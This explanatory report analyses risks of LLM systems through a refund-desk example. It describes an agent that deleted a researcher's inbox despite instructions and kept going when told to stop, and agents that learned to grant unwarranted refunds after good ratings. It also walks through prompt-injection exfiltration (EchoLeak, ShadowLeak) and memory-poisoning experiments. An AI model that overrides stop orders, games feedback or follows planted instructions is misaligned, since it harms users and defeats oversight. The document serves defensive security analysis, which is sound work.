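Researchers showed that an outsider could get data out of Copilot by sending an employee an email. If Copilot later retrieved that email while answering one of the employee's questions, hidden instructions in the email could lead it to put sensitive information into its answer. The answer could be formatted so that the software displaying it sent the information to an outside server, without the employee clicking on anything. According to Ravia, the attack could expose anything in the model's context, including the chat history, the documents Copilot had fetched, and the names of the user and the organisation.

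Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025, before the researchers published the details in June, and customers didn't have to do anything. Nobody reported any use of the flaw against a real customer. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, whereas its score in the US National Vulnerability Database was 7.5.

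Microsoft has published a general account of its defences, which doesn't name EchoLeak. The company assumes that some hidden instructions will get past its filters, so it tries to block the ways data can leave. Where it can't block them, it relies on the user. Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, for example, but the user has to send it. Blocking data from leaving seems more promising than trying to recognise every hostile email, because there are endless ways to phrase an instruction and far fewer ways to contact a server. However, Copilot already removed outside links from its answers and restricted which servers the page could contact, but the researchers still found routes that neither measure covered. Microsoft has also kept working on detection, and announced in a notice (Microsoft, 2026) that its email security product would quarantine messages containing instructions aimed at AI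 assistants.

EchoLeak shows that a seemingly read-only system can do harm. The model had no tool for sending anything, but the software that displayed its answers could contact other servers. Whether a system is read-only therefore depends on all of its parts, including the software that displays its output. System B would be exposed to a similar attack if the clerk's screen loads outside content that appears in a draft, and much less exposed if the screen shows only plain text.

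System B still looks more like a component than an agent. The shop should add hostile emails to its tests and check what the clerk's screen can contact, but both are extensions of an ordinary security review. The shop doesn't need to test long sequences of actions, because the model doesn't take any. What the system can read also matters. Copilot could read nearly everything the employee could. If System B had that much access, the shop might reasonably give it its own threat model without adding the approval rules and whole-case tests that System E needs.

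Web access makes "read-only" even harder to apply, because opening a web page sends a request to a server, and that request can carry data. A second attack, ShadowLeak, targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail and web browsing. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the researchers succeeded in 100% of repeated controlled tests. The attack's requests came from the service's own servers, so a company watching its employees' computers could have missed them. The 100% applies to one attack on one set-up, not to such attacks in general, but the attack shows that a browsing tool belongs with the tools that send messages as well as with those that read outside material.

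### Rules based on combinations

EchoLeak needed an email from outside, access to private data and a way to send the data out. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, generalizes this to a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could be used to steal data. Models follow instructions in the text they read and can't reliably tell who wrote them, so an attacker who supplies some of that text can sometimes direct the system to send out private data. Removing any one of the three conditions prevents the theft.

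Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found this type of flaw since 2023, and says vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. But users now combine tools from different suppliers. A mail reader from one company and a web browser from another may each pass a security review, but nobody has reviewed the two together.

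Willison is also deeply suspicious of filters that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Real attempts aren't independent. A filter that stops one email will probably stop others like it, but attackers can also learn from their failures.

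Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

Under Meta's rule, an agent that needs all three in the same session shouldn't operate autonomously. It needs a person's approval or "another reliable means of validation". The main difference from Willison's trifecta, which is about stolen data, is that Meta includes sensitive systems and changes of state, so its rule also covers an agent that pays the wrong person.

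Meta illustrates the rule with a hypothetical email assistant and three ways to protect it. The assistant could process mail only from trusted senders. It could run in a test environment with no private data. It could also be limited to sending emails to trusted recipients or sending them after a person has checked the draft. Each option removes or restricts a different property, and the developer can choose the one that limits the product least.

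The two rules give different results for the refund desks:

| | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| System B | Two of three, plus external communication if the clerk's screen loads outside content | Two of three, with the same exception |
| System D | One of three: untrusted content | All three, if the payment code counts as part of the system |
| System E | All three | All three |

Data could also leave System B through the clerk. The customer who wrote the email may be the attacker, and the clerk will send that customer a reply. If a draft contains someone else's home address, the clerk is the last person who can catch it. Meta's rule allows this because a person checks each message. Limiting the search to the sender's own records would be more dependable, because the model would then have no access to anyone else's address.

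System D passes the trifecta test because it holds nothing worth stealing, but a customer who writes a convincing enough email can still collect up to $200. Under the Rule of Two, D needs supervision because it processes untrustworthy input, has access to a payment account and changes its balance. Meta wrote that rule for agents, so applying it to D is a stretch, and an assessor who looked only at the model would find only the untrustworthy input. But the stretched rule gives the better answer. Ordinary code could do some of the supervising by checking that the order exists and that nobody has already refunded it, though no code can tell from an email whether the kettle was really cracked.

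System E has every property on both lists, and the shop can't filter out untrustworthy input because its customers write it. The shop could limit searches to the verified customer's own orders, so that an attacker would mostly get their own data. That would address much of the trifecta, but Meta's rule would still require a clerk or some other reliable check on payments. Meta also permits an agent to switch properties during a session. For instance, it could browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it gets access to internal systems. That doesn't help System E, which has to read the customer's email before it can decide whether to pay.

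### What the combination rules leave out

Both rules concern attackers. Meta acknowledges that its rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and that a user may approve a warning without reading it. In one of its examples, an internal coding agent writes and runs code on a company's production systems with as little human intervention as possible. This setup satisfies the rule if the company filters what the agent reads by author to keep out untrustworthy text. An attacker would find this agent hard to hijack, but it could still bring down the company's website by running bad code, so it needs its own owner, tests and monitoring. System E's double refund didn't require an attacker either. Satisfying the Rule of Two therefore shouldn't exempt a system from separate treatment.

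The incident record also raises some doubt about how much weight prompt injection deserves. For its latest list, OWASP (2026) compared practitioners' views with thousands of real incidents. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but on incident counts alone it wouldn't have made the top ten, Infosecurity Magazine reports. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to prevent it, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That is plausible, and EchoLeak fits it, since researchers found the flaw and Microsoft fixed it before anyone is known to have used it. But the count would also be low if the threat were overrated, so the count alone can't show which explanation is right.

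Besides giving a model's mistakes more effect, tools might change how it behaves. Khoo and colleagues cite three papers from 2025 for the claim that agents are more prone to unsafe behaviour than the models they are built on. If so, a developer's safety tests of the model alone could make System E look safer than it is. But an agent usually differs from its model in its instructions and loop as well as its tools, so comparing the two doesn't by itself show that the tools are responsible. To measure the tools' effect, a tester would have to change only the tools.

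The case for looking at combinations doesn't depend on that effect. A reviewer can judge the worst that one call can do from the kind of tool, but has to look at the combination to judge whether an outsider could bring it about. Suppose the shop adds a tool to System B that opens the tracking links customers send with their returns. The tool only reads web pages and is only one addition, so a reviewer who counts tools would probably approve it. But the customer chooses the link, and opening it contacts a server that the customer may control. System B would then have private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out without the clerk, a combination that ten more searches of the shop's own refund policy would not create.

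## Persistent memory: when past inputs shape later behaviour

An organisation can check a system's tools before launch, but most of what the system will remember arrives afterwards. The second question in OWASP's guide to finding agentic threats is whether the agent relies on stored memory to make decisions. People use "memory" to mean at least four different things, and only some of them create a new kind of risk.

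### Four things called memory

| Kind | Example at the refund desk | Who can write to it | Who reads it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current context | The email, order record and tool results for one case | The shop's code, the customer, and any tool that returns text | The model, during this case | Until the case closes |
| Document store | The refund policy | Staff | The model, whenever a search finds the page, and staff | Until someone edits or removes it |
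| User profile | "Prefers store credit" | A model, from conversations, and sometimes the user | The model, in that user's later cases, and sometimes the user | Until something updates or deletes it |
| Self-written notes | "Cracked kettles are usually genuine claims" | The model, based on whatever it has read | The model, in later cases that look similar | Often indefinitely |

*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) separates agent memory, which keeps changing as the system works, from retrieval over a fairly static body of documents. The two share much of their technology, so a software diagram doesn't always show a reviewer which one a system uses. A box labelled "vector database" could hold a shop's policies or the model's own notes.

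*Enabling Personalized Long-term Interactions in LLM-based Agents* (2025) describes a user profile that starts as a form with empty categories, which a model fills in and revises as the user talks. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) argues for profiles in readable prose because users can find and correct mistakes in them more easily than in hundreds of separate stored facts.

The software that saves a memory isn't always the model that answers the user. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) describes two common designs. In ChatGPT, the model selects what to save and calls a memory tool to save it. With Mem0, an open-source memory product, a separate program processes the conversation and selects what to keep. Systems also differ in how they retrieve memories. One design puts every saved memory into each new conversation, so a bad entry might affect every case. Another fetches only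 the memories most similar to the current request, so a bad entry might affect only a few.

The risk depends mainly on whether text from an outsider can pass through a model into something a model later reads, without anyone checking it. That normally can't happen with the refund policy, but it can easily happen with a profile or the notes in System C.

### How a note changes the risk

Suppose a customer tells System C on Monday that the shop never asks for photos of cracked items. The customer may be lying or mistaken.

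1. System C drafts a reply, and then saves a note: "No photo needed for cracked items."
2. The case closes and the email leaves the context. The note remains, with no sign that it came from a customer and not from the shop's policy.
3. On Friday, someone else reports a cracked teapot. The software finds the note because the cases look alike, and adds it to the model's input.
4. System C drafts a reply that offers a refund without a photo. It then saves a second note, recording that this is how the desk handled the teapot.

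By Friday, the customer's claim has become more credible just by being stored in memory. *AgentCanary* (2026), a set of security tests for agents, found that most agents rarely examine stored knowledge as carefully as new input from outside, although Claude Opus 4.6 resisted much better than the rest. Because of the second note, deleting the first also no longer solves the problem.

A filter that scans Friday's email will find nothing wrong with it. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) explains why this undermines a common safety argument. If a system forgets everything between tasks, its designers can consider each task separately and conclude that the system behaves well if its current input is clean and its current tool calls are authorised. That reasoning fails once an old record can influence a new task.

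If several users share a store, a bad entry can also spread between them. OWASP describes a hypothetical customer service application in which an attacker plants false refund policies in memory that other agents consult. One user's entries can also affect another user without an attacker. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) tested agents that could see the stored preferences of many users. Each preference was labelled with its owner's name, and the instructions described other people's preferences as only weak hints. The agents still sometimes applied the wrong person's preference. In the examples, the other user had once ordered the same drink hot, or preferred business-class flights.

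Finally, the stored notes change over time. If the shop tests System C in March, it tests the model, the code and the notes as they are then. By September, the model and code may be identical, but the notes could contain six months of customers' claims and System C's own conclusions about them.

### Experiments with hostile memories

Pulipaka and colleagues tested delayed attacks on six models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. They gave an assistant a document containing text designed to make it save a false memory about the user. Later, in a new conversation without the document, they checked whether the assistant retrieved the memory and acted on it.

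Models differed widely in how often they saved false memories meant to change an agent's later actions, but results varied much less once an entry was saved. When the models managed their own memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 6.5% of the false entries and GPT-5.4 saved 97%. Once an entry was in the store, the software retrieved it in 94% to 98% of related tasks, and the models then acted on it in 60% to 89% of cases. Even Claude followed 60% of the false entries when the researchers put them in the store. It therefore seems best to stop a false memory before the system saves it.

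Defences at that stage worked unevenly. A simple instruction not to form memories from outside content barely helped GPT-5.4, which still saved 97% of the false entries about a user's preferences and beliefs. An automatically optimised instruction cut this to zero and reduced Kimi-K2.6's rate from 95% to 6%. But when the researchers let the attack adapt to the new instruction, Kimi-K2.6's rate rose back to 65%.

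*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) examined more closely what happens after the first write to memory. The researchers built 155 series of tasks, such as handling email or bank payments, and ran them with five open-source memory systems. In the main experiments, one tool result in the first task contained a hostile instruction, and the attacker did nothing more. When all the tasks in a series were of the same type, the instruction influenced at least one later task in 15% to 46% of the series, depending on the memory system. Tuning the attack to each system raised the range to 30% to 71%.

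The paper distinguishes persistence, where the original bad entry comes back, from propagation, where the system has since written new entries that contain the same instruction. It found both in all five memory systems. It did not test any defences.

In another experiment, each memory held about 50 harmless conversations before the attack. The attack then succeeded in at most 5.3% of later tasks, probably because many other entries could be retrieved instead of the bad one. Letta, the memory system most affected when it started empty, wasn't affected at all. With another system, Memora, the attack still succeeded at least once in 45% of the series. A full memory is not necessarily more dangerous than an empty one, but a shop that compared memory products only when they were empty could easily buy the wrong one.

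### Errors without an attacker

The experiment closest to a refund desk involved no attacker. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) simulated 100 rounds of customer service with an agent that remembered its past actions and the ratings customers gave them. Every ten rounds, the agent was tested on ten requests. Its behaviour was stable at first, then suddenly got much worse at round 60. The logs showed that, shortly before, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it associated refunds with good ratings.

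Those tests used only ten requests each and an old model, Qwen2.5-72B. But Shao and colleagues also gave seven stronger models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, handwritten past experiences in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In 40 cases, they checked whether a model would repeat whatever had earned good feedback, even against the interests of the user or the company. The models did so 71.8% of the time on average, and never did so without the memories. Telling the models to treat memories as references and not rules reduced the rate to 51.4%, which is still far too high to trust them with refunds.

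The handwritten experiences were meant to tempt the models, so 71.8% is not an estimate of how often this happens in practice. Some failures are also just as common without memory. In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) put misleading entries into agents' memories and compared the results with those of the same models without memory. When answering questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe advice in 67% of first-round cases with the memory and 27% without it. But in tasks that involved using tools, the two models they compared failed 77% to 78% of the time with or without it. If a shop finds System C making mistakes, it should therefore rerun the same cases without the notes before concluding that the notes are the cause.

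### Does memory make a system an agent?

System C has memory but can't send anything or make payments. It doesn't choose steps towards a goal, so it isn't an agent as defined here. Calling it an agent because it has memory would also make the label depend on how its notes are saved. If the model saves them through a memory tool, System C has a tool and might count as an agent under a loose definition, but if a separate program saves the same notes, it has no tool.

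System C is harder to assess than System B, even though a clerk checks every draft. The clerk sees one draft at a time. Suppose a bad note makes System C slightly too generous, but each draft looks reasonable on its own. If clerks approve 200 refunds of $60 that the shop's policy would have refused, the shop loses $12,000 even though no one made an obvious mistake. To notice this, someone has to compare drafts from before and after the note.

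If the shop wipes System E's memory after each case, no false note can carry over from Monday to Friday. But a hostile email can still get System E to pay the wrong person within one case, and the shop still can't list the sequences of steps System E might take. It remains an agent and still needs the same whole-case tests.

Memory is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for being an agent. It makes any system harder to assess and probably matters most when combined with tools. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) found that biased memories changed the values every tested model entered in its tool calls, even when only a small fraction of the memories were biased. In System E, such memories could put the wrong amount in a payment request, while in System C the clerk would have a chance to correct the amount.

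### The database objection

Someone might object that none of this is new. System B's model retains nothing between calls, but it reads customer records that change every day, so past events shape the combined state of the model and the database. Ordinary business software has worked this way for decades, and companies don't write a new threat model every time a record changes.

As the objection says, looking for a component labelled "memory" is a poor test. Wiping System E's notes doesn't erase the refund in the order database or the emails in the sent folder, and System E may read both when the customer writes again. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers gave agents harmful goals and turned off their memory feature. Some of the agents still passed the goals on to later agents through shared files. Ding and colleagues' term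 "persistent state" likewise covers task lists, permissions and unfinished commitments as well as memories.

But an order database works differently from a set of notes. After the payment goes through, code writes "refunded: $60" to the database in a fixed format, and the shop can check the entry against its bank statement. A note is free text that a model wrote after reading an email. The shop has no similar record to check it against, and the model may later treat it as advice about what to do.

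A better distinction is between checked records and unchecked text that returns as input. If System E writes a summary of each case in the order database's comments field, that field is memory for risk purposes, whatever the shop calls it. A customer's email-only reply setting hardly matters, even though it stays in their profile for years.

### Controls for memory

Tool restrictions limit what one call can do, but memory controls need to cover an entry from when the system saves it until nothing that depends on it remains.

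**Provenance.** Each entry should record which case it came from and whether its source was a customer, staff or the model's own reasoning. If the shop later discovers a hostile email, it can find the notes that came from it. Labels do less to help the model. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated data stores to which a model keeps adding its own answers, and found that source labels made no difference unless they helped distinguish true entries from false ones. Putting the label "written by System C" on every note would not do that.

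Checking new entries against the rest of the store can make matters worse. In the same simulations, a filter that admitted only consistent entries helped the false majority, and the stores ended up about 99% false. When the researchers added a limited amount of verified data, the timing mattered more than the amount, because the first few steps largely determined where a store would end up. These were artificial stores with many false entries from the start, and the results depended heavily on how the model retrieved entries. Still, if early human checks help in the same way, the shop should review System C's first hundred notes carefully instead of spreading the same effort over a year. Reviewers should also look at notes together, since *MemPoison* (2026) found that entries that look plausible one by one can do harm in combination.

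If notes expire after 30 days unless someone renews them, false notes have less time to do damage, and rewriting has less time to distort what notes say. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) followed memories through repeated rounds of summarising and found that dates shifted and plans turned into facts. At the refund desk, "will send a photo" could become "sent a photo". But expiry can also delete correct memories. In the same experiments, removing a correct memory raised the failure rate by more than 90 percentage points on questions that depended on it. Anything the desk needs permanently should therefore go into the document store, where staff maintain it.

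**Separation between users.** The survey of memory security reports that, in experiments with invented users, any of three measures stopped one user's entries from reaching another: dividing the memory store, filtering entries by owner, or checking ownership before the model sees the result. All three rely on ordinary code, which is more dependable than asking the model to ignore other people's data. However, System C could no longer learn from one customer that a certain kettle often arrives cracked, though a member of staff could add that to the product information instead.

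**Rollback.** OWASP recommends keeping snapshots of memory so that operators can investigate a problem and restore an earlier state. Deleting the bad entry is often not enough. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) explain in *More Memory, Worse Agents* that a faulty rule affects how an agent handles later tasks, and the agent may then derive the same rule again from its records of those tasks. Their evidence for this is a correlation between earlier and later faulty rules, so it isn't conclusive. Restoring a full snapshot avoids the problem but loses every good entry added since the snapshot. Ding and colleagues reviewed 435 works on persistent state and found that rollback was the rarest capability, so an organization may have to build it.

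Wang and colleagues propose storing fewer conclusions. Their agent keeps records of what happened, works out guidance for each new task and then discards that guidance. With the model Llama 4 Scout, it completed 31% of simulated science tasks, compared with 7% for an agent that kept both the records and the rules it had derived from them. With the stronger Gemma 4, the first agent completed 54% and the second 56%, a difference well within random variation. Old rules may do more harm to weaker models, but results from two models are weak evidence for this.

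**Repeated testing.** The shop should regularly run a fixed set of cases on a copy of the live memory store, then run the same cases with an empty store to see what difference the notes make. The time between tests should depend more on how many cases the system handles than on how many days have passed. Shao's agent seemed fine at round 50 and had gone wrong by round 60. A busy refund desk could handle that many cases in a morning, so the shop should also watch for sudden changes in the share of requests that end in a refund.

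An option that takes less work is to keep the memory store from changing between tests. *Semantic Density Does Not Predict Agent-Memory Collapse* (2026) cites an experiment in which an agent that kept updating its own memory became less accurate than one with no memory, while the same agent with a frozen memory performed consistently. System C could propose notes during the month, and staff could review them as a batch and release them together. It would learn more slowly, and the reviewers would miss some bad notes. But people would maintain the notes much as they maintain the refund policy, and the shop could test each batch like any other software release.

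## Downstream consequences: authority, reversibility and human approval

Tools, memory and control over the steps all describe how a system works. Another view is that a framework should look mainly at what happens after the model produces an output, regardless of who or what chose the steps. If the shop pays a customer $60 for a kettle that never cracked, it loses $60 whether a clerk, a rule or a model made the mistake.

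On this view, System D looks worrying because it pays out refunds that nobody checks, even though it counts as a component by most of the other markers. System A looks harmless, but only while its clerk is attentive.

### What makes a consequence worse

Five properties affect how much damage a bad output does.

| Property | What it means | Example at the refund desk |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | What a system's accounts and permissions allow it to do in other systems | System E's account can refund any order. System A has no payment account |
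| Reversibility | Whether someone can undo the effect, and at what cost | The shop can delete a bad draft but can't unsend an email |
| Scale | How many people or cases one fault reaches | A wrong rule about cracked items affects everyone who reports one |
| Speed | How much happens before anyone can step in | At one payment every ten seconds, System E makes 1,000 payments in under three hours |
| Correlation between errors | How far mistakes share a cause and so happen together | System E misreads one type of delivery note and pays wrongly every time it sees one |

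The authority to act doesn't always belong to the model. In System D, the payment code has the authority to pay and does so whenever the label is "refund". The model can't request a payment, so a list of what each model can call would show nothing for System D. A reviewer has to follow the model's output to the account that acts on it.

Reversibility also comes in degrees. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) distinguishes effects that are reversible, compensable, pausable and irreversible. The shop can restore a deleted draft, make up for a rude email with an apology and a voucher, and stop a wrong payment in the afternoon if payments leave the bank overnight. But if System E emails one customer's address to another, nobody can make the recipient forget it. The paper recommends describing "undo" by its consequences, not by the command, since cancelling a tool call doesn't remove data that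 someone has already copied. It also argues that actions that are harder to repair need more evidence and independent review beforehand.

*Can You Undo It?* (2026) implements a similar idea in software. A classifier sorts each proposed tool call into one of five classes, R0 to R4, and by default a gate requests approval before any call in R2 to R4 runs. The class can depend on the deployment as well as the tool, because a deletion is recoverable only if the organization deploying the tool keeps backups. The paper doesn't propose reversibility as a replacement for severity. That seems right, because an email containing someone's bank details can do much more harm than one with a typo, though neither can be unsent.

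Ding and colleagues found that rollback was rare in general, and rarer still for effects on outside systems, such as payments and deletions.

An agent's coding error can spread to many applications. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of incidents, reports that an agent from the app-building service Lovable wrote a login check backwards, so it blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. More than 170 applications were released with the flaw, and one exposed 18,697 user records.

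An agent that works through a sequence of operations should in principle leave time for someone to step in, but in the incidents that the same paper examined, that time ran out before anyone could. Telling an agent to stop doesn't always work either. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox anyway, and carried on when told to stop. The shop's emergency stop for System E should therefore be a switch that disables the payment account rather than a sentence in the model's instructions.

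Correlation, the tendency to make the same mistakes, is the least familiar of the five properties. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) explains it using academic reviewing. Human reviewers make plenty of mistakes, but their mistakes differ and partly cancel out when an editor combines several reviews. Models trained on similar data are likely to share their mistakes, and a trick that fools one copy of a model works on the others. Similarly, a model that handles all refund requests may misjudge the same sort of request every time, whereas ten clerks would make different mistakes.

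### What errors cost

The following numbers are made up to show how the calculation works. The shop gets 10,000 refund requests a month, the model wrongly approves 2% of them, and each refund is $80. That makes 200 errors a month. The loss depends on how many of them someone catches:

Loss = requests × error rate × share of errors missed × refund

| | Errors caught | Wrong refunds paid | Monthly loss |
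|---|---|---|---|
| System A, careful clerk | 90% | 20 | $1,600 |
| System A, overloaded clerk | 30% | 140 | $11,200 |
| System D, no check | None | 200 | $16,000 |

The model is equally good in all three rows. With an overloaded clerk, System A is closer to System D than to a well-run System A, though a diagram of the software would look the same with either clerk. A framework that treats System A lightly because "a human reviews every output" relies on a catch rate that the shop has probably never measured.

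These figures are averages, and they are a good guide only if errors are independent. In that case, System D would wrongly pay about 160 to 240 refunds in almost any month, and the shop could budget for the loss as it would for shoplifting.

Average losses can understate the risk of a shared fault. If System E misreads a new delivery note and wrongly pays $200 in each of 1,000 cases, the shop loses $200,000, which is more than a year of System D's ordinary losses and possibly enough to close a small shop. If this happened in one month out of a hundred, it would add only $2,000 to the average monthly loss, so the fault would look much less serious than an overloaded clerk.

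Such faults can arise without an outside change. *Preventing agentic AI drift* (Amla, 2026) describes a customer service agent that issued a refund it shouldn't have, received a glowing review, and then began granting refunds more freely. This is an anecdote without figures from a senior executive at Kyndryl, a company that sells AI governance, but Shao and colleagues' simulated agent went wrong in much the same way.

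The $200,000 calculation does not depend on whether the model chooses its own steps. System D can pay up to $200 per request, so 1,000 wrong labels at that limit would cost the same amount. System E has more ways to reach a bad payment, including the double refund, and gives reviewers fewer places to look for them in advance.

A daily limit on total refunds can contain fast errors by either system but may miss slow ones. If the shop normally refunds $25,000 a day, code could halt payments when the day's total reaches $40,000. A fault that made all 1,000 wrong payments in one day would then cost at most $40,000, not $200,000. But spread over 30 days, the same fault would add less than $7,000 a day, keeping the daily total under the limit. To catch the slow version, the shop would have to look for a pattern, such as an unusual number of refunds for one product. Holding payments overnight would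 give it time to look, but honest customers would have to wait a day.

### Do people catch the errors?

The example depends heavily on whether the clerk catches 90% or 30% of errors. Recent experiments suggest that 30% is realistic for some kinds of error, and that approving an agent's actions may be harder than checking a draft.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The researchers had planted the errors. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of those where the figure came from the wrong cell. They caught only 31% when spotting the error required understanding the rules for valid figures, although the rules were at the bottom of every screen. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made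 no consistent difference.

A clerk checking System A's drafts does both kinds of work. Noticing that a draft says $600 instead of $60 is like spotting a swapped digit, while noticing that the policy doesn't cover this type of damage is more like applying the emissions rules. So the shop's catch rate for policy errors could be near 30% even if the clerk isn't overloaded. That makes the clerk weak protection against a shared fault of this type. If clerks missed 69% of 1,000 wrong refunds of $200, the shop would still lose $138,000. A clerk would probably notice something odd long before the thousandth case, but an experiment with ten tables per person can't test this.

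People also tend not to know when they have missed something. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people wrote small programs with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't reveal. Participants fixed 28 of these 71 defects, or 39%. In 79% of the cases they got wrong, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent about 11 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 6 minutes on the others. The time a clerk spends on a draft may therefore be a better warning sign than the clerk's confidence.

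Visible failures made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed its checks, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failed task and the defect. These numbers are small, but the shop could still try slipping known bad drafts into the clerks' queue, which might keep the clerks alert and would let the shop measure their catch rate.

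Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest study of how people approve an agent's actions. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers to work with its coding agent, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

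Anthropic has an interest in this result because the post announces an automated reviewer that replaces the prompts. The testers worked in a test environment with nothing to lose, so the 13.6% may be too low for an engineer protecting a real database. These two points explain the decline over a session less easily, and the decline fits the approval fatigue Anthropic had already described.

The automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic reports that people blocked only six commands that the reviewer had let through, so using both would have caught 943 of 1,053, or just under 90%. In this test at least, adding a tired human to the software made almost no difference. Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

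The people in that experiment had to understand commands. Yan used ordinary language in a test of 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants whose approval was required for every action allowed 40.3% of these unrequested actions. They were selective. Most allowed a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome, but only about a fifth allowed a public post saying that the user was away.

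Yan also tested whether people would do better by setting rules in advance. A second group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, including spending money and deleting things. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and when asked, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions. Overall, their block rate for these actions was about 20 percentage points lower than that of people who reviewed each action individually, yet people in every group reported feeling in control. The study involved no real money or data, and its design can't show why the second group approved more. Still, it suggests that a manager who sets System E's payments to "ask" has mostly postponed the decision.

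Human approval might work better if prompts showed the effect of each action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval. In others, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files, so the user had little basis for a decision. A clerk supervising System E should see "Pay $60 to this customer, who already received $60 on Tuesday" rather than the text of a payment request.

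Fewer prompts might help too. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), which models a reviewer who tires, concludes that sending more actions to a person can make a system less safe. Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its individual permission requests. That difference is a reason to try asking people to approve plans, although it may arise because plans need more changes, not because users read them more carefully. System E's clerk might approve one summary per case, and only when the refund is above $100 or the customer has several recent claims, while code enforces the rules it can check.

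### Improper output handling and excessive agency

Two entries in OWASP's list of risks for applications might cover a wrong payment. Excessive agency concerns systems with more functions, permissions or autonomy than they need. *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* covers insufficient validation and handling of model output before other components receive it.

In one of OWASP's examples, users ask a model in a chat window to write database queries. Someone asks for a query that deletes every table, and the software runs it without checking it, so all the tables are deleted. Most of OWASP's remedies apply to the receiving software, which should treat the model like any other user and check what it sends. Developers can also use query templates with gaps for values, which the model's text can fill without changing what the query does.

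OWASP explicitly separates output handling from excessive agency, describing output handling as a matter of insufficient scrutiny. But its own example, in which a query deletes database tables, could belong to either entry. Checking the query would have prevented the deletion, as would using a database account without permission to delete tables.

System D falls between the two entries. Its structure looks like an output-handling problem, because the model returns text and other software acts on it. But the usual checks would not catch the customer's false claim, since "refund" is one of the labels the programmer allowed and contains no hidden code to remove.

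Excessive agency fits the harm better because one of its three causes is the lack of an independent check, and System D pays without one. However, OWASP describes agency as the ability a developer gives a model-based system to call functions or interface with other systems, and System D's model can't call anything. Someone assessing the whole application would probably file System D under excessive agency, while someone assessing only the model would file it under output handling.

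The choice of entry could affect how soon anyone fixes System D's problem. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists excessive agency third in the 2026 edition and improper output handling last. In OWASP's announcement, Michael Bargury of Zenity, a security company that supports the project, called excessive agency the risk on which expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly. A company that works down the list in order would reach the problem early or late depending on who filed it. It would do better to apply a remedy from each entry. The payment code should check the order before it pays, and a person should approve payments above some amount well below $200.

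### Consequence as a marker of agents

If consequences matter so much, a framework could simply call a system an agent once its outputs have serious effects. The standard counterexample is a credit score:

1. A credit-scoring model takes in someone's financial history and returns a number. It has no tools and chooses no steps.
2. A bank that relies on the number may refuse a mortgage, and the applicant may lose the house.
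3. A system can therefore have severe consequences without acting.
4. So severe consequences don't make a system an agent.

Restricting the marker to direct effects, on the grounds that the bank and not the model refuses the mortgage, would not fix it. System D's model would then have no direct effects, because the payment code makes the payment, and neither would System E's, because the harness runs every tool call. There is always an intermediate step between a model's output and its effect on the world. Systems differ in whether a person makes a real decision at that step, and the experiments above suggest that this is hard to establish from a job description.

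Like the credit score, an ordinary chatbot can cause harm without being an agent. Air Canada's chatbot only wrote text, but it made up a refund policy and the airline had to give a customer back $880, Fortune (2025) reports. In an extreme case, text alone could contribute to a catastrophe if it taught someone to make a weapon. Conversely, the agent with the calculator and policy search is harmless, even though it chooses all its own steps. Severe consequences are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for being an agent, and the argument from the credit score seems to succeed.

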